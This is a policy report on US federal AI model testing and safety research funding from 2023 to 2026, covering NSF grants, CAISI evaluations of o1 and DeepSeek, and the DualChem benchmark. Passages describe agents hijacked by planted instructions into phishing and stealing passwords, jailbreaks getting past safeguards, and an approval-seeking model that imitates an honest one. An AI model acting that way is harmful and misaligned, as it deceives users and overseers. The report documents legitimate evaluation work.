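Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The Secretary must then apply the framework to every "major" AI system.

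| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary has named organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The assessment framework is complete |
| 1 January 2028 | The department has assessed all its major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends, and another part of the department takes over |

By early December 2026, only the first deadline had passed. The department must brief Congress after each of the first four steps, but section 1533 does not require it to publish anything, so outsiders may learn little about the team's progress.

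The choice of the Chief Digital and AI Officer to head the team is questionable, because that officer's job is to get AI into use quickly. The officer's organisation also runs Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for intelligence and command, which is presumably major enough to need assessment. The law does not require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to be represented on the team, though the Secretary may add representatives from offices the law does not list.

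A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions. If 40 analysts used the launcher recogniser, it would not count as major, however serious its mistakes. It would still undergo the ordinary tests, which the cut has made harder to oversee.

On 13 November 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programmes will continue. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the office's new website named only two officials. The department would not confirm who was running Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were vacant.

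### One science of measurement, or two?

Much of the launcher calculation would also apply to a system that recognises tumours. Recall, margins of error and withheld test data work the same way for a hospital and an air force, so it is wasteful for each to work them out separately. The department also buys models from the same companies as other customers. If the Center has already measured how often a commercial model obeys instructions hidden in an email, military testers could start from that result. Section 1533 encourages this by requiring procedures for using other agencies' assessments.

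There are good reasons to keep some of the work separate, though. Civilian testers mostly lack the security clearances and knowledge of enemy tactics that a realistic test needs, and they cannot use an air base and a crew for a month. The department may also run a different version of a model from the one the Center tested, so relying on the Center's score could give false confidence. Engineers often compress a model to fit an aircraft's computer, which can change its errors, and the manual tells testers to check for this.

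The better arrangement is probably to share methods, software and unclassified results, while the department continues to run its own field tests and decide which systems to accept. NIST could help most with the statistics of combining a large laboratory test with a small field test, which requires little classified information. But someone in the department would still have to judge whether a civilian result applies to a particular weapon, and the 2025 cut removed many of the independent staff who could have made that judgment.

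## The NSF and basic alignment research, 2022–2026

The Defense Department studies how AI fails because it has AI systems to deploy. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has no systems to deploy, so it is freer to fund research that no agency needs yet. Much of this research is investigator-initiated, meaning that a scientist proposes a question, other scientists judge whether it is worth pursuing, and nobody has to deliver a usable product.

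### How an NSF grant differs from a DARPA contract

A professor who wants to know why some image recognisers work well in fog and others don't can send the NSF a proposal of about 15 pages on the question and the method. A programme officer reads it, usually with three to ten outside experts, and they consider whether the work could advance knowledge and whether it could benefit society. The NSF tries to decide within six months. If it funds the proposal, the professor has to report every year, but the grant does not depend on finding a particular answer.

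DARPA instead starts with a goal. A programme manager might decide that the armed forces need a system that recognises 90 per cent of vehicles in fog, hire four teams to build one in three years, and halfway through drop the two that are furthest behind. This works well when somebody can define success in advance, because otherwise the manager has nothing to measure the teams against.

Peer review panels have to agree, so they may turn down unusual proposals. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who is performing the duties of NSF director, announced experiments with "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal the panel might reject. Stone also wants more prizes and milestone-based payments. The NSF would set the objectives for these and let the scientists choose the methods, which would make part of the agency more like DARPA.

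### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's main programme on AI safety fell between the two models, since the agency chose the topic but let researchers choose the questions. The programme took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the research website Alignment Forum. The NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024.

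Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, took part in the programme. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million. The funders could watch the peer review and read reviews with the names removed, but the NSF made the decisions, and the funders' employees could not take part in proposals.

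In each round, the NSF expected to make up to five smaller awards of at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four larger awards of at most $1.5 million over four years. If it had made all nine awards at their maximum amounts, they would have totaled $10 million, the amount it had planned for each year.

Applicants had to explain how they would show that a whole system was safe, from its sensors to its actions. For a delivery drone that uses a learned model to spot people, the designers would first state the safety property in plain English, for instance that the drone never comes within two metres of a person. They would justify this choice and list the conditions under which the property holds, such as moderate wind and a working camera. They would then need a method for establishing how far the drone satisfies the property, and a rigorous test of that method in simulation or on a prototype.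 Checking the vision model alone would not be enough, because the drone could spot every person and still turn too late. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

The NSF asked for all this because a good score on a fixed set of test cases says little about rare accidents. If a system fails with probability *p* on each flight, the number of flights without a failure needed to show this with 95 per cent confidence is

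*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Testing whether a drone fails no more than once in 100,000 flights takes about 300,000 flights, all in conditions like those it will meet in service. Few university laboratories can do this, so researchers try to prove part of the result mathematically or search simulations for the worst cases. The programme also covered systems that keep learning. Michael Littman of the NSF told Federal News Network that it aimed for software that stays safe as it adapts to new data.

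The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. It also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, which DARPA's GARD programme was already doing. It invited work on the internal logic of trained models, and its list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment.

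### What the money paid for

In October 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for controlling them.

In a fairly typical project at the University of Pennsylvania, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas proposed a feedback loop between designing a system before its release and monitoring it afterwards, according to the university's GRASP Laboratory. A robot in an unfamiliar place has to explore to learn, but exploring can be dangerous, so its designers need to know which information is worth the risk. In 2024 Matni, Pappas and two colleagues published an algorithm that picks the experiments most useful for controlling a machine, and proved how quickly the resulting controller improves as data accumulate.

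Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was studying how a model can recognise data unlike anything in its training. In 2024 the group published HaloScope, a method for detecting false statements by a language model. It takes many of the model's unchecked answers, picks some out by a pattern in the model's internal activity, and uses them as rough examples of falsehoods to train a detector. On a test built around common misconceptions, the detector reached an AUC of about 0.79, almost as good as one trained on answers that people had labelled. The detector can flag an answer as probably false, but it cannot explain why the model gave it.

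Only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard were seeking mathematical assurances that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois was developing algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

The choice of projects partly reflects who applied and partly what the NSF had asked for. The grant-holders met other researchers in Philadelphia in February 2025, and most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of machines run by software, according to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). These fields are good at proving that a system stays within stated limits. For example, software can sometimes check, for every permitted input, that a small neural network keeps a drone from hitting the ceiling. The participants found that such proofs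 were hard to extend to large models and that strong guarantees for language models were difficult to get in practice. They also could not agree on a single concise definition of safety.

The programme no longer takes proposals. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has archived its page. The longest projects from the second round could run until 2028. The agency still funds related work through its ordinary programmes, including *Controlling Generative Models* ($594,753) and *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* ($600,000), a project to find the principles that explain when and why frontier models work so well.

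### The NSF since 2025

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems stopped accepting proposals a year before President Trump returned to office, so his administration's cuts did not end it, but they do make a successor less likely. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations of NSF grants and that the White House also flagged awards to cut. A member of the board that oversees the NSF told CBS News that the administration dismissed all 22 members in April 2026 (*Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*).

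Congress has been more generous than the administration. It gave the NSF's research account $7.18 billion for fiscal 2026, the same as in 2024. But Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates from the agency's spending plan that its six traditional research directorates, including computing, lost a combined $860 million, or 16 per cent. A newer directorate for technology and partnerships gained $283 million. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), reported that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. That sum probably overlaps with the $860 million. Widder has spent a career making the case for the NSF and is hardly neutral, but the cuts to all six directorates exceeded the 5 per cent limit Congress had set for each.

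By late June 2026 the NSF had made about half as many awards as at the same point a year earlier. It had also replaced the traditional directorates' 37 divisions, including the three that ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with new sections. Scientists on loan from universities no longer held supervisory jobs. Losing them as supervisors could matter a good deal in AI, where a programme officer who left research five years ago may not recognise the important questions.

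The NSF's leaders say they are strengthening basic research. In August 2026 the agency issued 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational work across science and engineering. Stone says researchers can ask for awards of five years or longer. Long awards would suit alignment theory, though alignment proposals would have to compete with those from the rest of computer science.

### A question that suits no agency

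Basic alignment science is research on why trained systems acquire the goals they do and how anyone could tell what those goals are. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent was still good at the game's jumps and obstacles, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no one could have discovered this from its training scores. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem, but a designer has to notice the ambiguity before trying that.

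A chatbot's training leaves far more room for such ambiguity. If people reward the answers they approve of, an honest model and one that only seeks approval will behave the same way whenever those people can tell true from false. Testers cannot distinguish the two by asking more questions whose answers they can check. They need a theory of which one the training is likely to produce, or a way to detect the difference inside the model.

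The NSF is the closest fit for this work, but its grants are small. The largest award in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came to $375,000 a year, enough for a few doctoral students but far too little to train a frontier model. To find out what causes a model to have a goal, researchers may need to train similar models many times, changing one thing each time, and the leading companies rarely share their training data. The NSF has paid for some of the resources that researchers lack. It gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large models, which the NSF said academics had no way of doing. It also gave $75 million to the research institute Ai2 for fully open models, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million, according to Ai2 (2025). Open training data would help alignment researchers, although the project's stated purpose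 is to speed up scientific discovery.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had a further obstacle in its rules, which required applicants to start from a safety property they could state precisely or measure. This is a good requirement for work on drones, but a large part of basic alignment research is working out what to measure.

DARPA wants its programmes to have a defence use and an end date. A manager could reasonably ask for a better detector of deceptive answers in three years, but could hardly set a deadline for explaining where deception comes from. IARPA's TrojAI programme ran out of time soon after it reached large language models, even though it addressed a much narrower problem. DARPA's AIQ programme seeks guarantees about a model's capabilities, not its goals.

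NIST is best at measuring properties that others have already defined. It could count how often a model lies once people agreed on what counts as a lie, but there is no agreed definition of a model's goal. But people used thermometers for well over a century before physicists had a good theory of temperature, and a crude but repeatable measure of deception might similarly help alignment theorists. The law lets NIST decide whether to do such research, and its other customers have more immediate requests.

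The Energy Department has the large computers that NSF grantees lack, but its laboratories base their research on the department's own missions, such as nuclear security.

None of these agencies is barred from funding basic alignment science, and the NSF has already funded work close to it through the Harvard grant. But each agency has more pressing priorities, so support for alignment research depends on individual officials who care about it, and a programme like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems can end on schedule without anyone having to decide that the work is finished.

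### Who else pays

One could reply that the government need not fund this research because philanthropies and AI companies already do. Some private grants fund work on the central questions. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study how far language models have developed internal models of their users and of themselves as distinct agents. That grant is about the size of the NSF's average award and is closer to basic alignment science than most of the agency's awards.

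Other funders support many researchers at once. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*, describes 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety funded by a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. *FAR.AI Grant Program* describes a fund for academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies supported the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

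Britain has gone further with the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute leads. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million by the time of the first grants, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, one of the partners, says each project can receive up to $1.3 million as well as computing resources.

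| Programme | Who pays | Published amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NSF investment in AI | US government | Over $700 million a year | NSF |
| Open models at Ai2 | NSF and Nvidia | $152 million | Ai2 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | £27 million (about $35 million) | UK AISI |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and two philanthropic funders | $20 million planned over two years | NSF |
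| FAR.AI grants | Open Philanthropy | $12 million | *FAR.AI Grant Program* |
| AI Safety Fund | Companies and philanthropies | Over $10 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety programme | Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Adams |

The programmes run for different periods, and most also cover safety work other than basic alignment science. The planned $10 million a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about 1.4 per cent of what the NSF says it invests in AI each year. The table leaves out research inside the AI companies, which may well cost more than any of the safety programmes listed.

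Company researchers are in the best position to do this work because they have access to frontier models. Alur and colleagues argue that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from. This seems only partly right for alignment, since a company will struggle to sell an assistant that ignores its users. But companies are mostly interested in fixing their next model. They have less reason to pay for a theory that would help their rivals equally, or to publish evidence that their own training methods are unsound.

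Philanthropies don't have that problem, but there are few of them. Open Philanthropy backed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the FAR.AI fund and the Harvard grant, so if it changed its mind, much of the field outside the companies could be affected. Government funding isn't necessarily steadier, as NSF grant-holders have found since 2025.

Britain's Alignment Project is a stronger reply, because it shows that a government can organise this work and that Americans can take part. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won one of its first 60 grants. Standard methods can train a good model, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training towards the solutions they want. This is basic alignment science, and the United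 States could benefit from the published results without paying for them. But the project received more than 800 applications and funded about one in 13, so it probably left good work for another funder to support.

One argument against a new federal institute is that it could isolate alignment theorists. They could spend years on models that no longer resemble the ones companies build, and they would still have to ask those companies for access. The Philadelphia workshop supports this argument, since Alur and colleagues want specialists in learning theory, large models, formal proof and human behaviour to work together. The risk of isolation is a good reason not to build a separate institute, but it isn't a reason to reject a separate budget. The NSF could run a permanent programme inside its computing directorate that pays for computing and drops the requirement to start from a defined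 safety property.

Access to models would remain a problem. The British institute both tests frontier models and makes grants, so its staff can see what the theorists are missing. In the United States, that knowledge is mostly at the Center. The Center works with the NSF and DARPA on AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control and robustness whose questions come from national security needs.

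## Model testing at the Commerce Department, 2023 to May 2026

The Center learns about frontier models mainly by testing them, usually with the developer's permission. This work grew out of Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. NIST had to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST says it also had to work with the Energy Department and the NSF to make test environments available.

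Two days later, the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, as the Center was first called. The order had not mentioned an institute, and the Commerce Department set it up under NIST's existing powers, which meant the department could close it at any time. It also meant the Center could stay open when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting requirement. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the Center's status temporary and urged the new administration to work with Congress to continue its technical work.

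The Center got access to models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as frameworks for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

### The 2024 division of labour

On 24 October 2024, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set out which agency should test commercial models for which risk.

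| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | The Center | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The Center | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the Center to plan them together |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Models that act harmfully on their own | The Center | No agency named |
| Threats to privacy and civil rights | The Center, where appropriate | No agency named |

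The Center was also the companies' main point of contact. If the NSA found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the Center would normally tell the developer, so that a company would not have to deal with half a dozen agencies separately. Agencies that tested models had to send the Center their results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. Any agency that wanted to use a model for national security still had to do its own evaluation for that purpose.

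Having two agencies test for cyber risks had some value because the Center could discuss an unclassified test openly with the developer, while the NSA could try attack methods that it would never show a company. The plan was weakest on biology and chemistry, where three agencies had 210 days just to draw up a roadmap for classified tests. All testing was voluntary for the companies.

The NSA and the Energy Department had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop their tests. That deadline fell a month after Biden left office, and every other testing deadline was later, so he was mostly assigning work to the next administration.

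Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about the government's own use of AI. The new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text does not mention NIST or the Center. In it, Trump asks the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security, but he does not divide up the testing of commercial models by risk. The Commerce Secretary had already restated most of the Center's role in June 2025, which gave that role a basis other than the rescinded memorandum.

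NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. The Center chaired the task force, which put the 2024 plan into practice. Its first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop evaluation methods together and to run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The task force continued after the plan ended, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

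### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

In autumn 2024 the Center and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested two models before their release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology and AI development.

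To test hacking ability, the Center used 40 "capture the flag" challenges from public competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing another, for up to 100 messages. It had ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success for the challenge to count as solved. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

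The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded each by the skill a person would need to solve it. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges solved | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges solved | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improvement made to machine learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
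| Software engineering tasks solved | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks solved | UK | 57% | 58% |

In biology, o1 without extra software did worse than human experts on every type of question except those about tables in research papers. It improved when the Center gave it bioinformatics tools, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

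The two institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with existing models, apart from some new skill in cryptography. There is little evidence for that exception. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including all of the 14 that each of its nearest rivals solved. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight by chance.

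The results also depended on how the testers set up the model. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November, the new Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the British apprentice-level tasks. In the December report it solved 46 per cent, an increase as large as its lead over o1. The institute may have tested a slightly different version or improved the software around the model. The technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also gives o1's score on these tasks inconsistently, as 46 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another.

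US AISI and UK AISI reported that they had little time to test o1, and that their early copy had trouble using tools and lacked some planned safeguards. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined attacker who spent more might have got better results from the model. Only two of UK AISI's challenges were at expert level, and none was at the level of a government's hackers. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release.

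The finding soon no longer reflected what AI could do. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025.

### A new name and a shorter list of risks

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center's new name in June 2025. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. Lutnick kept most of the duties Biden had assigned the Center in his memorandum, including its unclassified evaluations and its role as the companies' main point of contact.

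Lutnick's list of risks, however, was shorter than the 2024 list, which had also included models that act harmfully on their own and threats to privacy and civil rights. The Center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" left the Center free to test for the omitted risks, but it no longer had instructions to do so.

The additions mostly concerned foreign competition. The Center was to compare American models with adversaries' models, track how widely people used foreign models, and look for backdoors in them. Its work against foreign regulation also began with this statement.

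Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But he also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found this somewhat contradictory.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the Center's core mission under a new name. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the name no longer included "safety" but thought Lutnick did not mean to abandon safety concerns. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a further sign that the administration was putting innovation first. By July Carvao had gone further, calling the new name a pivot from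 long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. NIST (2025) had given its advisory committee a more bureaucratic account in June, emphasising that the Center would stay inside NIST and keep working with its other AI programmes.

ARI was probably right about the Center's routine work with American companies, which continued. OpenAI later said that its collaboration with the Center and the British institute had included joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse and security tests of whole products. Carvao's reading better fits the Center's published evaluations, because the most prominent ones after the renaming were of Chinese models.

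### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025 the Center published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

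- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
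- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's rules), R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking result matters most to a business that wants to build on DeepSeek. In the Center's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. But NIST's announcement does not give the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60 per cent against 5 per cent, or 6 per cent against 0.5 per cent, and a business would treat those cases very differently.

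The jailbreak result is less informative about criminal misuse, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models or gpt-oss and retrain them to remove their safeguards. In the 2024 joint test, publicly known jailbreaks also got past the built-in safeguards of an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in most cases.

The political test covered only the Chinese government's narratives. It could show that DeepSeek's models repeated those narratives more often than American models did, but not whether American models had a political slant of their own.

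The evaluation found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models but did not test whether every foreign model shared them. In the announcement, Lutnick went well beyond these findings, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader in another country could reasonably wonder whether the Commerce Department would have published the opposite result as eagerly.

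In April 2026 the Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reported that it was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. The Center also described it as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, though about eight months behind the American frontier.

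| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
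| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To get the overall rating, the Center borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

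*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The Center rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The Center estimated the lag in months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and comparing the two trend lines. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

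DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The Center had good grounds for preferring its own figures. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, because the Center created the benchmark and had not published it, though this also means outsiders can't check the result.

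The eight-month figure is less certain than it looks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests but still finished 199 points behind it. A single ability score cannot properly describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, so the total depends on how the Center weighted the subjects. It weighted all five equally, which made the one hacking test count three times as much as each mathematics test. Different but equally defensible weights could have made the lag several months longer or shorter. V4 Pro's hacking score was also partly an estimate, which the Center calculated from a subset of the tasks using the same statistical method.

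The V4 Pro report covers only ability and cost. It doesn't repeat the 2025 tests of hijacking and jailbreaks, though these bear more directly on whether the model is safe to use. The lag mainly measures competition between the two countries. It also has some security value because it suggests how long it may take before anyone can download a model with the skills of today's leading American ones. The Center later joined UK AISI in testing the hacking skills of another model, Kimi K3, which UK AISI said trailed the leading American models.

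### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, four days after the DeepSeek report, the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Five leading American developers had agreed to let the government test models before release. Each company gained a single official channel for questions that several agencies might otherwise have raised separately.

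NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST had published detailed results for only a small share of them, and the Center later halted its public reports. A company may be more willing to share an unreleased model if the results stay private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the tests were sound or whether the developer acted on the results.

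Developers often gave the Center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and someone may eventually get past the refusal. Testers therefore want to know what the model could do without its safeguards and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The o1 evaluation dealt almost entirely with the first question.

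The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. Under the 2024 plan, the Center mainly led the unclassified work and left most classified tests to others. Classified testing lets specialists use real intelligence about how a hostile state makes weapons or breaks into networks. But if a model gives a dangerous answer, the specialists may be unable to tell the company's engineers exactly what was wrong with it unless those engineers have security clearances. The Center should help with this because it chairs TRAINS and is also the companies' point of contact, so its staff can try to turn a secret finding into advice that a developer can use.

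These agreements cover models before public release. The Center has a separate agreement with the General Services Administration on evaluating models that agencies are about to buy.

### DualChem

The Center doesn't write all its tests itself. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models. The resulting benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) credits the Center and other government experts with helping to set the benchmark's scope and question categories.

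Earlier chemistry tests mostly asked models for something obviously harmful and counted refusals. DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning a synthesis. A legitimate chemist might ask them, but the answers could also help someone make a dangerous substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private.

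Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was differed a good deal from the experts'. Even when a model identified a harmful use for a question, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

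This is a useful finding about safeguards, because it suggests that teaching models to recognise dangerous questions will not be enough. It is weaker evidence about how much the models would help an amateur, which Scale also set out to study. That help, known as uplift, is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other sources)

A model could answer every question correctly and provide no uplift if the answers were already in a textbook, or get a third of them wrong and still help a great deal by explaining the one step its user could not work out. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give two groups the same harmless but comparable task and let only one group use the model. That would take longer and cost more than running 600 questions through 30 models.

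Scale's independence is also open to question. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025, and Scale has told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests for the government in any other field. The Center can reduce the problem by keeping control of what each benchmark covers and checking the scores itself. The slow pace may be harder to fix, since DualChem appeared 20 months after the agreement, and developers replace their leading models several times in that time.

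## The national laboratories of the Department of Energy, 2023–2026

The Center can discuss most of its questions about hacking or chemistry with the company whose model it is testing. A test of nuclear weapons knowledge is different because the correct answers are secret. Most of the people allowed to know them work at the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. The laboratories report to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

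### Who runs the laboratories, and who can hire them

The government owns all 17 national laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them. For example, a group that includes the University of California runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The department assigns the work, pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, and can choose another contractor when the contract ends.

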